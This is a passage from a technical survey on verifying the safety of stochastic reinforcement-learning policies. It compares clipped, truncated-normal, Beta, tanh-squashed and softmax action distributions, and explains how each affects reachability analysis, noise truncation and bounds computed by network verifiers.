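The analyst can bring the policy back into the reachable set by truncating the noise first. If the noise ξ stays within [−k, k], the sampled action lies between m − kσ and m + kσ. Clipping never reverses the order of two numbers, so the clipped action lies in

[clip(m − kσ), clip(m + kσ)]

For an abstract state, the interval runs from the lowest value of m − kσ in the region to the highest value of m + kσ. Clipping happens only after ξ is drawn, so the tail mass δ stays the same and the proof that counts it toward the failure probability still holds.

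With m = 0.8, σ = 0.5 and k = 3, the truncated interval is [−0.7, 2.3] and the clipped action set is [−0.7, 1]. A failure budget of 10⁻⁶ over 50 steps requires k = 5.61, which widens the truncated interval to about [−2.0, 3.6], so the clipped action set is the full range [−1, 1]. In general, the clipped set excludes some actions only if kσ is less than the distance from the mean to the farther action limit.

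How much the analyst gains depends on this condition. In the example with σ = 0.2 and k = 5.61, kσ is 1.12, and the truncated reachable set touches the unsafe set at step 21 instead of step 9. The step would also be 21 without clipping, because the upper limit cuts off part of the action set only when x is below 0.12. With σ = 0.5, kσ is 2.8, so the action set is the full actuator range in every safe state, and truncation doesn't help at this budget.

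The walking policy that He and colleagues trained fails the condition by a wide margin. Its typical σ is about 2.2, on an interval of width 1. An episode has up to 1,000 steps with 80 samples each, so a budget of 10⁻⁶ requires k to be about 6.8. The truncated set would exclude commands only if a mean were more than about 14 interval widths beyond a limit.

Clipping can also reduce the tail mass that the analyst has to count. If m + kσ is above the upper limit u, the action set already contains u, and any sample beyond m + kσ is clipped to u. Only the lower tail can then produce an action outside the set, so the tail mass to count falls from δ to δ/2. Where the full actuator range is harmless, the analyst can use it as the action set and count no tail mass.

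In the example with σ = 0.2 and k = 4.9, the probability that the state leaves the safe interval [−0.98, 0.98] is at most 9.6 × 10⁻⁷ per step without clipping, or 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ over 50 steps. With clipping, no action can take the state out of this interval while |x| is at most 0.88, so the bound for those states is zero. Closer to the edge, only outward noise matters, and the bound is 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ per step. The state needs at least eight steps to get beyond 0.88, so only the other 42 steps contribute, for a total of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵. Because the per-step bound now depends on the state, the analyst has to take the worst case at each step and add these up with the union bound.

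### Branching on the point masses

The analysis can also use the point masses to split each step into three branches: the action is exactly l, exactly u, or somewhere in between. In the branches at the limits, the action is known exactly, so the next state is known as precisely as the current one. The formulas for the point masses give the probability of each branch.

Fujita and Maeda use the same split to train policies. Every sample beyond a limit has the same effect on the environment, so their training algorithm replaces the Gaussian density there with the total probability beyond the limit. They prove that this reduces the variance of the gradient estimates without introducing bias.

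In an abstract state, the branch probabilities are intervals. For the example's states between −0.9 and −0.7, the mean ranges from 0.7 to 0.9. With σ = 0.5, the probability that the action is clipped to the upper limit is between 0.27 and 0.42. The intervals for all abstract states define an interval Markov decision process, a finite model whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in intervals. A model checker can use this model to compute an upper bound on the failure probability.

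The split is most useful when one point mass holds almost all the probability. For example, if m = 3 and σ = 0.5, the action is exactly 1 with probability 0.99997, so the analyst can treat it as 1 and add the remaining 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ to the failure probability. This is a form of truncation with a single-point action set.

When the mean is well inside the limits and σ is small, the split does not help. At x = 0 with σ = 0.2, each point mass is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, and the middle branch still contains every action between the limits. The analyst then has to truncate the middle branch or divide it into smaller intervals. With d independent actuators, there are also 3ᵈ combinations of branches per step, or about 1.5 × 10³⁸ for 80 muscles.

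### Where the clipping happens

Clipping can happen in the policy's own code, in a wrapper between the policy and the environment, or in the environment itself. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats it as part of the environment. If b is the unclipped sample, the environment's new transition rule is the old rule applied to clip(b). Reachability analysis can use either description, because clipping a Gaussian policy's actions produces the same distribution of states whether the policy or the environment does it.

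Where the clipping happens matters when someone moves the policy to another system. He and colleagues note that Stable-Baselines3, a widely used training library, clips only the copy of the action that it sends to the environment and stores the unclipped sample for training. Anyone who exports the network and writes a new sampling loop has to add the clipping again. Otherwise the deployed system receives unclipped Gaussian samples, and a proof based on limits of [−1, 1] no longer applies.

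Even if the simulator clips actions, its limits may differ from the hardware's. If the simulator clips at ±1 but the motor saturates at ±0.8, the verified model includes actions the real system can't take, and it predicts the wrong next state whenever the policy outputs an action above 0.8 in magnitude. A proof for the wider range doesn't automatically hold for the narrower one, because the weaker motor may be unable to bring the system back from a state near the edge of the safe set. Some hardware shuts down in response to an out-of-range command instead of saturating, and clipping doesn't model that behavior.

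Policies that receive their previous action as an input raise a similar problem. If the wrapper feeds back the unclipped sample, this input is unbounded even though the actuator command is bounded. The analyst then has to truncate the noise to bound the network's input.

### Truncated-normal policies

A truncated-normal policy samples from a Gaussian conditioned on the interval [l, u]. Its density between the limits is

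f(a) = φ((a − m)/σ) / (σZ)

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Z is the normalising constant,

Z = Φ((u − m)/σ) − Φ((l − m)/σ)

Z is the probability that the original Gaussian sample falls within the limits. Dividing by Z spreads the probability outside the limits over the interval in proportion to the density, whereas clipping puts it at the endpoints. To sample, the software draws y uniformly between 0 and 1 and returns m + σΦ⁻¹(Φ((l − m)/σ) + yZ).

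In the example with m = 0.8, σ = 0.5 and limits [−1, 1], Z is 0.655. The two policies compare as follows.

| | Clipped Gaussian | Truncated normal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the action is exactly 1 | 0.345 | 0 |
| Probability that the action is at least 0.9 | 0.421 | 0.116 |
| Average action | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Support | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |

Training with clipping and then switching to truncated sampling weakens the policy's average push back towards zero by about a quarter at x = −0.8. The total-variation distance between the clipped and truncated action distributions in this state is 0.345, so a failure bound for one policy is of almost no use for the other.

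The clipped Gaussian and the truncated normal have the same support, so their sure reachable sets are identical. With fixed actuator limits, neither set depends on the network, and the analyst still has to truncate the noise in the analysis to get one that does. If the mean is within the limits, the probability that a truncated-normal sample is more than kσ from the mean is at most δ, the corresponding probability for the Gaussian.

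### Beta policies

The Beta distribution is bounded from the start. For a number y between 0 and 1, its density is

h(y) = Γ(α + β) / (Γ(α)Γ(β)) · y^(α−1) · (1 − y)^(β−1)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to real numbers. The policy network outputs the two shape parameters α and β, and the action is l + (u − l)y. Chou, Maturana and Scherer (2017), in *Improving Stochastic Policy Gradients in Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this policy. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2021), in *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution*, used it with PPO. Their network adds 1 to a positive output for each parameter, so both are above 1 and the density has a single peak.

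When α and β are both above 1, the density falls to zero at both limits. The support is still the closed interval [l, u], because every interval of actions inside it has positive probability.

The analysis can also truncate Beta policies, using quantiles instead of standard deviations. Raising α or lowering β shifts the whole distribution upwards. If a network verifier bounds both parameters over an abstract state, the lower end of the action set is the δ/2 quantile for the smallest α and the largest β, and the upper end is the 1 − δ/2 quantile for the largest α and the smallest β. For every state in the region, the probability of an action outside this set is then at most δ.

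Because the Beta distribution has lighter tails than the Gaussian, the action set can be narrower. With α = β = 12 and limits [−1, 1], a Beta policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. All but 2 × 10⁻⁸ of its probability lies within [−0.86, 0.86], whereas the corresponding interval for a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation is [−1.12, 1.12]. This is only one symmetric case, and there don't seem to be published reachability results for Beta policies.

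Researchers adopted Beta policies to improve training. Chou and colleagues argue that clipping biases the training of a Gaussian policy, and Petrazzini and Antonelo derive the bias as the difference in value between an out-of-range action and the limit that replaces it. This difference disappears if the environment clips the action, because an out-of-range action then has the same value as the limit. Fujita and Maeda assume that the environment does this, and they address high variance instead of bias. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), on training a legged robot to ride a skateboard, describes the bias as a feedback loop: a wider distribution produces more out-of-range samples, which push the policy further out.

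The measured benefits of Beta policies vary. On a simulated lunar landing task, Petrazzini and Antonelo's sampled Beta policies scored 273.6 on average, compared with 219.0 for Gaussian ones. In the muscle task of He and colleagues, a Beta policy had a slightly higher return than the clipped Gaussian and put 15% of its actions near a limit, compared with 89% for the Gaussian. The textbook-style overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that Beta policies need careful numerical handling when the shape parameters are very small or an action is close to a limit.

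Petrazzini and Antonelo's results also show how much a sampled policy can differ from its mean. On a car-racing task, their Gaussian policies scored 890.5 on average when they sampled actions. When the same networks always took the mean action, they scored only 370.4 and could not follow the track.

### What truncated-normal policies do to training

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared clipped and bounded policies more broadly in *Truncated Gaussian Policy for Debiased Continuous Control*. They use "boundary action bias" to mean the tendency of clipped Gaussian policies to choose actions at or near the limits regardless of the task, and they measure it by the Gaussian's probability outside the limits. They argue that the bias reinforces itself because limit actions dominate the training data and PPO treats out-of-range samples as distinct actions, even though the environment clips them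 to the same value. On HalfCheetah, a standard simulated running task with limits of ±1, the largest Gaussian means reached a magnitude of 3 to 5.

Lee and colleagues replaced the clipped Gaussian with a truncated normal whose location parameter m always stays within the limits. They found that it could overcorrect. A clipped Gaussian with a mean far beyond the limit chooses the limit almost every time, but a truncated normal with m at the limit still spreads its samples over the interior. They therefore multiplied σ by a factor that shrinks as m approaches a limit. For limits of ±1 and their default settings, the factor is

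0.99·√(1 − m²) + 0.01

It leaves σ unchanged at the centre and reduces it by 40% at m = 0.8 and by 99% at the limit.

All policies were trained with PPO on eight tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with ten runs per task, and on four tasks with 38 or 61 action dimensions. In five of the eight MuJoCo tasks, clipped policies took roughly 10 to 30% of their actions within 0.01 of a limit, compared with about 0 to 2% for policies with bounded distributions. In the two tasks that involve reaching or pushing an object, this share was almost zero even for clipped policies. In the high-dimensional tasks, it was close to 50% for the clipped Gaussian and almost zero for both truncated versions.

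Scores did not simply follow these rates. With an initial σ of 0.5, the normalized average over the eight tasks was 0.747 for the scale-adjusted truncated normal, 0.679 for Fujita and Maeda's method, 0.609 for the ordinary clipped Gaussian, 0.554 for the plain truncated normal and 0.311 for the Beta policy. With an initial σ of 1, the plain truncated normal beat the clipped Gaussian by 0.435 to 0.373, and the scale-adjusted version again scored highest, at 0.812. No distribution was best on every task, and the Beta policy, despite its low average, was best on the humanoid task at the smaller σ.

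The study did not include reachability analysis. All its policies have action limits of ±1 in every state, so taking limit actions much less often doesn't change the sure reachable set. But the scale adjustment should help an analyst who truncates the noise. With σ = 0.5 and k = 5.61, the action set at m = 1 would be only about 0.03 wide, whereas the plain truncated normal would still need the full range. One disadvantage is that a truncated normal has no point masses to branch on.

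### Limits that depend on the state

To shrink the sure reachable set without charging any tail mass, the interval has to vary with the state. Suppose the example's policy samples from its Gaussian conditioned on an interval that moves with the mean, [m − 0.9, m + 0.9]. Then

|x'| ≤ 0.9|x| + 0.09

so a state that starts within 0.9 of zero stays there. The failure probability is exactly zero over any horizon. With σ = 0.2, the new limits are 4.5 standard deviations from the mean and remove only 7 × 10⁻⁶ of the Gaussian's probability, so the controller behaves almost as before. With σ = 0.5 they remove 7%, which is a noticeable change to the policy.

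The designer can also derive the interval from a safe set. To keep the state within [−0.95, 0.95], the sampler would allow only actions for which x + 0.1a stays in that range. Every action is allowed while |x| is at most 0.85, but at x = 0.95 only actions from −1 to 0 are. The system is then safe whatever the network's weights are.

Clipping to such an interval gives the same guarantee as truncation, and Fujita and Maeda's method allows limits that depend on the state. The choice between clipping and truncation mainly affects training. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* notes that projecting actions onto the allowed set can produce zero gradients, because many samples become the same action. Its method instead truncates the policy's distribution to the allowed set.

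The difficulty is to train such a policy correctly. The log-probability of an action, which the training algorithms need, is now

log π(a|x) − log Z(x)

where π is the original Gaussian density and Z(x) is its probability inside the allowed set. An earlier version of the approach left out the second term. But Z depends on the network's weights, so leaving it out can point the gradient in the wrong direction.

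When the allowed set is a box and the action components are independent, Z is a product of one-dimensional terms, and the distribution's entropy also has an exact formula. Z has no such formula for a general polytope, a region bounded by flat faces, so the method fits one box inside the polytope and another around it, and uses their exact values to bound Z and the entropy from below and above. It estimates each quantity as a weighted average of its two bounds, with a weight of 1/2ᵈ on the outer box in d dimensions. To sample from a polytope, the method draws from the original Gaussian until a sample lands inside. After a fixed number of failures (100 in the speed tests), it switches to a slower random walk that stays within the set.

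On 6,000 randomly generated cases with two to six dimensions, the weighted average had the lowest median error. In training, however, the outer box alone gave the best returns with both PPO and SAC on two tasks that involve steering around obstacles to a goal, in two and three dimensions. It did so even though its estimates of Z were the least accurate in three or more dimensions. The paper attributes this to numerical trouble when Z is very small, which a slight overestimate avoids. Policies that used the uncorrected log-probability and entropy failed to learn these tasks. On a third task, stabilizing a quadrotor, the exact formulas for boxes gave the highest returns with PPO, but the uncorrected version did slightly better than the approximations when the allowed sets were polytopes.

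These approximation errors change which policy the algorithm learns, but they do not affect safety because the sampler returns only actions from the allowed set. The safety guarantee depends on the allowed sets, which the experiments compute by reachability analysis. This computation assumes a robust control invariant set, which is a region where some action can always keep the system inside despite disturbances. It also needs a model of the dynamics, which for the quadrotor is a linear approximation.

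The designer therefore has to do the reachability analysis before training, and the controller needs the set of allowed actions for its current state before every action. An analyst who receives a finished policy with fixed limits, and cannot change how it samples actions, still has to either count the probability in the tails as possible failure or compute reachability probabilities.

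## Squashing actions with tanh

Soft actor-critic (SAC) keeps its actions within the actuator limits with a smooth function instead of clipping. The policy draws a sample u = m + σξ from a Gaussian and executes

a = tanh(u)

The tanh function is close to a straight line of slope 1 around zero and flattens towards −1 and 1. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) used it to bound the actions of a Gaussian policy, and *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) calls the result the most commonly used action distribution for continuous control. For an actuator with limits other than −1 and 1, *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic* (2020) multiplies the tanh output by half the width of the actuator's range and adds the midpoint.

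### The squashed density

Since tanh is strictly increasing, a is at most y exactly when u is at most artanh(y), where artanh is the inverse function. The probability of this is Φ((artanh(y) − m)/σ), and differentiating it gives the density of the action:

p(y) = φ((artanh(y) − m)/σ) / (σ(1 − y²))

The factor 1/(1 − y²) comes from the slope of tanh. Where the slope is low, tanh maps a wide range of u to a narrow range of actions, which raises the density there, as *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) explains. Training code uses the logarithm of this density, often with a small constant added to 1 − y² to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The constant affects what the policy learns but not which actions it can take.

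Squashing with tanh keeps every action strictly between −1 and 1. Unlike clipping, which produces point masses at the limits, it gives no single action positive probability. The support is still the closed interval [−1, 1], so the sure reachable set again doesn't depend on the trained weights. In the one-dimensional example, nine actions below 1 can take the state from 0.1 only to just under 1, so the squashed system is safe for nine steps, compared with eight for the clipped system.

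That extra step exists only in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating point, tanh(u) rounds to exactly 1 once u exceeds about 9.0, and in 64-bit once u exceeds about 19.1. Such samples can be common. He and colleagues found that 3.9% of the sampled components in one set of squashed muscle policies were beyond ±10. A sound analysis should therefore use the closed interval.

### Truncation passes through exactly

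Suppose the analyst truncates the noise at k standard deviations. The sample u then lies in [m − kσ, m + kσ], and because tanh is increasing, the action lies in

[tanh(m − kσ), tanh(m + kσ)]

Conversely, if the action is in this interval, u was in the original one. Squashing therefore does not change the tail mass δ, and the proof that adds δ to the failure probability still holds as written. With k = 3, the intervals compare as follows.

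| m | σ | Interval for u | After squashing | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | [−0.3, 0.3] | [−0.291, 0.291] | [−0.3, 0.3] |
| 0 | 0.5 | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−0.905, 0.905] | [−1, 1] |
| 2 | 0.5 | [0.5, 3.5] | [0.462, 0.998] | [0.5, 1] |
| 2 | 0.1 | [1.7, 2.3] | [0.935, 0.980] | 1 only |

The width of the action set is the width of the interval for u times the average slope of tanh over that interval. The slope, 1 − tanh²(u), is 1 at u = 0, 0.42 at u = 1, 0.07 at u = 2 and 0.01 at u = 3. Squashing therefore hardly changes a narrow interval around zero, but it shrinks the interval in the last row from 0.6 to 0.045. It never widens an interval, because the slope never exceeds 1.

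In the third row, nearly all of the remaining width comes from noise that moves u back towards zero. The half of the interval above the mean maps to [0.964, 0.998], and the half below it maps to [0.462, 0.964]. A larger k lowers the lower end further, to −0.67 at k = 5.61. A saturated mean gives a narrow action set only if kσ is too small to bring u back to the steep part of tanh.

Either squashing or clipping can give the smaller set, depending on the interval for u. When the interval contains zero, the squashed set lies inside the clipped one. When the whole interval is on one side of zero, squashing also moves the endpoint nearer zero towards zero, which can make the set wider than the clipped one, as in the last two rows. Clipping also gives a smaller set when the mean is far outside the limits. With m = 3, σ = 0.5 and a tail mass of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, a clipped policy needs only the single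 action 1, while a squashed policy needs the set [0.762, 1].

One benefit of clipping approximately carries over to tanh. In the third row, extending the upper end from 0.998 to 1 means that only the lower tail counts, which halves the tail mass.

In the one-dimensional example, applying tanh to the existing Gaussian delays the failure of the truncated analysis by one step. With k = 5.61, the reachable set touches the unsafe set at step 22 instead of 21 for σ = 0.2, and at step 10 instead of 9 for σ = 0.5. Squashing weakens both the noise and the policy's push back towards zero. Since tanh preserves signs, the worst-case action at a state x > 0 points outward exactly when kσ > x, with or without squashing. So when σ = 0.2 and k = 4.9, the system still cannot leave the interval [−0.98, 0.98] without a tail event.

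The same argument applies to any increasing squashing function. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies* (2024) points out that the density formula only requires the function to be invertible. But if the function mixes several action components, the image of a box is generally not a box, so the analyst has to enclose a curved set, although the tail mass stays the same. For one-dimensional actions, the adjoint-matching paper compares tanh with squashing by the error function. A standard Gaussian sample passed through erf(u/√2) is uniform on (−1, 1), so truncating the Gaussian removes a share of the action range equal to the tail mass. To exclude a tenth of the action range, the analyst would have to count a probability of 0.1 per step as failure.

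### Saturation and two-peaked densities

A large σ sends many samples into the flat parts of tanh, where they pile up near both limits. Setting the derivative of the log density to zero shows when this creates two peaks. Any peak must satisfy

u = m + 2σ² tanh(u)

For m = 0, this equation has one solution if σ is at most 1/√2, about 0.71. If σ is larger, it has three, which correspond to two peaks and a dip between them at zero. With σ = 1, the peaks are at actions of about ±0.96, where the density is 0.77, compared with 0.40 at zero. For the same σ, the second peak disappears once |m| exceeds 0.53. The density still falls to zero at the limits, because the Gaussian tail shrinks faster than 1/(1 − y²) grows.

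Two peaks can be useful in training. Geiß, Al-Hafez and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated humanoid with 92 muscles to walk and run, and suggest in *Exciting Action* that this shape may suit muscles, which are inactive for much of the gait cycle. It doesn't help the analyst much, because the truncated set is an interval that contains both peaks and everything between them. The middle is too probable to leave out and count as failure. Even with σ = 10 and m = 0, 12% of the actions lie between −0.9 and 0.9.

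Trained policies do saturate tanh. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) examined a trained SAC policy and found that 46.4% of the samples fell where the slope of tanh is below 0.05, meaning actions beyond about ±0.975. *FastDSAC* (2026) drops tanh because the gradients vanish near the limits, and restricts the Gaussian's mean to an interval instead. The samples are still unbounded, so its policy needs the analysis for plain or clipped Gaussians.

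He and colleagues traced saturation partly to the entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards randomness. When they trained squashed PPO policies for their 80-muscle walking task with a bonus for the entropy of u, which always pushes σ up and doesn't depend on the mean, 71% of actions fell in the outer 5% of the range at either end. With no bonus, 30% did. With a bonus for the entropy of the action after squashing, as in SAC, which also pulls the mean towards the centre, 19% did. For the policies trained with the bonus on u, setting the noise to zero in the same states still left 61% of actions in those outer ranges, so the means themselves had moved into the flat parts of tanh.

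The same choice affects what truncation can prove. He and colleagues repeated the experiment on a simulated dog that learns to stand, with 38 action dimensions and 1,000 steps per episode. A failure budget of 10⁻⁶ then requires k to be about 6.67. Converting the average log σ of each group into a typical σ gives the action set for a component with mean zero:

- With the bonus for the entropy of u, σ is about 0.85 and the set is practically the full range.
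- With the bonus for the entropy of the action, σ is about 0.40 and the set is [−0.990, 0.990].
- With no bonus and a penalty on the squared mean of u, σ is about 0.22 and the set is [−0.90, 0.90].

The last of these policies scored 465 on average, compared with 594 for the second, although each average covers only three training runs. Even the narrowest noise in this experiment excludes only a tenth of the range when the mean is centred, and narrowing the noise that far may have lowered the return.

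### Linear bounds on tanh

So far m and σ have been known numbers, but over an abstract state they vary, and a network verifier has to bound them. Many verifiers enclose each nonlinear function in the network between two straight lines over the interval of its possible inputs. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the next step, back-substitution, which uses these lines to express each neuron's bounds in terms of earlier neurons.

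Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, give a simple way to construct the lines. For the upper line, they fix a slope α and compute the smallest offset that keeps the line above the curve:

β = max (tanh(z) − αz) over the input interval

The maximum is at an endpoint or where the slope of tanh equals α, at z = ±artanh(√(1 − α)). The verifier only has to evaluate these few points. Every slope gives a valid bound, so an optimizer can search for slopes that tighten the final result.

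The linear bounds on tanh are tight on narrow intervals and loose on wide ones. If both lines are parallel to the chord joining the curve's endpoints, the vertical gap between them is 0.007 on [−0.3, 0.3], 0.37 on [−1.5, 1.5], and 0.87 on [−3, 3]. On the widest interval, the upper line reaches 1.43 at the right end, although no action can exceed 1.

Verifiers therefore split wide intervals and bound each part separately, a technique called branch-and-bound. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extends it from particular activation functions to general ones. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) notes that bounds are generally loosest before any splitting, and that even tight linear bounds are sometimes too weak to settle a property. According to Marzari and colleagues, splitting the input region takes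 an exponential number of verifier calls in the worst case.

Networks with tanh in their hidden layers are still hard to verify. Kern and colleagues checked whether small pixel changes could alter an image classifier's classification of 100 images. The classifier had six layers of 500 tanh neurons. The established verifier α-CROWN certified 10 images with its initial lines and 20 after optimizing the slopes. The new method certified 16 and 21, respectively, but took about 38% longer with optimization.

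A policy that uses tanh only to squash its output avoids most of this difficulty. The verifier can bound m − kσ and m + kσ, and the analyst can then apply tanh to the two numbers. This adds no error to the range of the action. The analyst can also remove tanh from the question. The upper end of the action set is at most 0.9 exactly when

m + kσ ≤ artanh(0.9) ≈ 1.472

This inequality is linear in m and σ, which is the form of property that Kern and colleagues' method checks. If the network outputs log σ, the exponential still needs its own linear lower and upper bounds.

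As with a plain Gaussian, the verifier should bound m + kσ and m − kσ each as a single output. Suppose that a coordinate s runs from 0 to 1 across an abstract state, with mean m = s − 0.5 and standard deviation σ = 0.3 − 0.2s, so the policy is noisiest where its mean is lowest. With k = 3, m + kσ equals 0.4 + 0.4s and never exceeds 0.8. Bounding m and σ separately gives 0.5 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.4. After squashing, the upper end of the action set is 0.664 with the joint bound and 0.885 with the separate bounds. Where tanh is nearly flat, bounding them separately would hardly matter, since tanh(3) and tanh(4) differ by only 0.004.

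Evaluating tanh at the endpoints gives the exact range of the action but not of the next state, which also depends on the current state. In the example with σ = 0.2 and k = 5.61, the action set over the initial interval [−0.1, 0.1] is [−0.840, 0.840]. Adding a tenth of the action to the state gives an upper bound of 0.1840, which is too high because it pairs the state 0.1 with an action that is possible only at −0.1. A linear bound on tanh accounts for the action falling as the state rises. A line with the slope of the chord lowers the bound only slightly, to 0.1828. The tangent to tanh at u = 1.02, the largest sample possible from x = 0.1, gives the exact bound of 0.1771. An analyst can therefore use the endpoints for the range of the action and optimized lines for its dependence on the state, or split the abstract state until the difference no longer matters.

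### tanh(mean) as the deterministic action

Operators often train a squashed policy with sampling and then deploy it without noise, executing tanh(m). This action is the median of the squashed distribution, because an increasing function maps the median of u to the median of a, but it is generally neither the mean nor the mode. With m = 1 and σ = 0.5, tanh(m) is 0.762, the mean action is 0.689 and the most probable action is 0.895. The mean is lower than tanh(m) because the curve flattens above m, so upward noise moves the action less than downward noise. The flattening also squeezes high values of u into a narrow range of actions, which raises the density there and shifts the mode upward. The mean has no exact formula, so analysts have to compute it by numerical integration.

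At evaluation, Haarnoja and colleagues approximated the most probable action with the mean of the policy distribution. *Rethinking Soft Actor-Critic in High-Dimensional Action Spaces* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this approximation is poor and that the errors accumulate over many action dimensions. Its corrected version evaluates the squashed density on a grid with a spacing of 0.0004 in each dimension and executes the action with the highest density. The paper reports higher rewards than with tanh(m) on each of four simulated humanoid tasks with 61 action dimensions.

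These results support using the mode on those tasks, but there is no general reason to prefer it. The mode depends on the coordinates, because m is the most probable value of u but tanh(m) is not the most probable value of a. Using the mode can also make the controller harder to verify. For σ below 0.71, the mode is approximately m/(1 − 2σ²) near m = 0, so with σ = 0.5 its slope there is twice that of tanh(m). For larger σ, it jumps from one peak of the density to the other as m changes sign. In the example with σ = 1, a controller that executes the mode takes an action of about −0.96 at x = 0.01 and overshoots to x = −0.09, then jumps back. The policy tanh(−x) has no such jump, and from the initial interval its state shrinks steadily towards zero.

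Removing the noise can also change performance greatly. Haarnoja and colleagues found that the mean action generally scored higher than sampling on a simulated four-legged robot. In the muscle experiment of He and colleagues, removing sampling lowered the average score from 13,829 to 899 for policies with a bonus for the entropy of u, and from 15,539 to 5,001 for policies with a bonus for the entropy of the action. On the standing dog, it raised the score of policies with the action-entropy bonus from 594 to 643. A safety proof is much easier to obtain for tanh(m) than for the sampled policy, but on the muscle task it would apply to a controller that walks far worse.

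## Branching over softmax action probabilities

A softmax policy chooses from a finite list of actions, so its action distribution has no tails to truncate. Each action leads from a state to one next state, and from an abstract state to one successor region. The union of these regions is the sure reachable set, which does not depend on the trained weights. To account for the policy, the analyst assigns each branch a probability and sums the probabilities of the branches that end in the unsafe set.

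The one-dimensional system needs a new policy for this. Suppose the actuator can only push left (a = −1) or right (a = +1), and the network outputs the logit x for left and −x for right. Then

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(2x))

and the average action is −tanh(x), which is close to the −x of the Gaussian policy. Starting from x = 0.1, the state can reach 1 within nine steps only if the policy pushes right nine times in a row. The probability of pushing right falls from 0.450 at x = 0.1 to 0.142 at x = 0.9, and the product of the nine probabilities is 5.8 × 10⁻⁶.

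This calculation is exact because it starts from a single state. Bacci and Parker point out in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that one starting state with finitely many branches gives a finite Markov chain, which standard methods can solve. A set of initial states contains infinitely many starting points, and rounding them to a grid takes a lot of computation. In *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Bacci tried enumerating every state to three decimal places for a related problem and stopped after six time steps because longer horizons took more than five hours.

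The alternative is to branch over regions. The 2020 paper did this for deterministic policies whose actuators sometimes fail. The failure probabilities were the same in every state, so each branch had one known probability. Under a softmax policy, the probability of an action varies within a region, so each branch has a probability interval.

### Bounding the logits over a region

Bacci and Parker's 2022 method represents abstract states as template polyhedra. The analyst fixes a list of directions in advance, and a region consists of all states x that satisfy δ·x ≤ c for every direction δ, with a separate limit c for each direction. Directions along the axes give rectangles, and adding the diagonals in two dimensions gives octagons. Custom directions can follow the boundaries between the policy's preferred actions. To enclose any set of states in such a region, one only has to find the set's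 furthest point in each direction.

The next step is to bound every logit over the region. The method uses mixed-integer linear programming, which optimizes a linear function under linear constraints while requiring some variables to be whole numbers. For a ReLU neuron with input y and output z, the constraints are

0 ≤ z − y ≤ Mb and 0 ≤ z ≤ M(1 − b)

where b is either 0 or 1 and M is a large constant. If b = 0, the output equals the input, which must then be nonnegative. If b = 1, the output is zero and the input cannot be positive. These are the two cases of a ReLU, so the constraints describe the network exactly, provided that M is at least as large as any value a neuron can take. If M is too small, the program leaves out real behavior and the bounds are unsound.

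With m actions, the solver solves 2m optimization problems, one for the minimum and one for the maximum of each logit. Each hidden neuron adds a binary variable, and the solution time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables. The networks in the 2022 experiments had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons.

### From logits to probabilities

Softmax is not linear, so the solver can't bound the probabilities directly. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(zⱼ) gives

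pⱼ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − zⱼ))

where the sum runs over all actions i other than j. The probability rises with the action's own logit and falls with every other logit. If each logit zᵢ lies in [lᵢ, uᵢ], then

exp(lⱼ) / (exp(lⱼ) + Σ exp(uᵢ)) ≤ pⱼ ≤ exp(uⱼ) / (exp(uⱼ) + Σ exp(lᵢ))

The upper bound on an action's probability combines the highest logit for that action with the lowest logits for the others, and the lower bound combines its lowest logit with the highest logits for the others. Both bounds are exact if the logits can vary independently.

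The upper-bound formula in the preprint of the 2022 paper is unsound because it uses 1 − lᵢ instead of lᵢ for the other actions. If the first of two logits lies in [1, 2] and the second in [0, 0.5], the first action's probability can be as high as 1/(1 + exp(−2)) = 0.881, but the preprint's formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.731. If the second logit instead lies in [−3, −2], the true probability is between 0.953 and 0.993, but the formula gives an upper bound of 0.119.

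The printed formula cannot be right in general, because adding the same number to every logit changes the formula's result but not the softmax. It is probably a misprint, since Bacci and Parker justify their bounds by noting that the exponential preserves order, and this argument leads to the sound formula. Anyone who reuses the method or relies on the reported bounds should still check which version the published code computes.

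### Tighter softmax bounds

The sound formula can still be loose, because it pairs the highest value of one logit with the lowest values of the others even if they occur in different states. Suppose a coordinate s runs from 0 to 1 across the region, with logits 1 + s and 0.5s. These have the same ranges as before, [1, 2] and [0, 0.5], so the formula puts the first action's probability in [0.622, 0.881]. But the difference between the logits is 1 + 0.5s, which lies in [1, 1.5]. The true probability range is therefore [0.731, 0.818], a third as wide.

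A verifier can bound this difference directly by changing the objective of the same program, because the difference is a linear function of the last hidden layer. For two actions, the resulting probability interval is exact and takes two programs to compute instead of four. For m actions, bounding every pairwise difference takes m(m − 1) programs instead of 2m. Both counts are six for three actions, but for ten actions the pairwise bounds take 90 programs instead of 20.

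With three or more actions, bounding each logit difference separately can again combine values from different states. Suppose the logits are 0, 2s and 2 − 2s, with s in [0, 1]. The first action's true probability lies between 0.107 and 0.155. Each of the other two logits exceeds the first by between 0 and 2, and combining the extremes of these differences gives the looser bounds [0.063, 0.333].

Linear bounds on the softmax itself can remove this error. The logarithm of pⱼ is a concave function of the logits, so it never rises above its tangent plane at any chosen point c:

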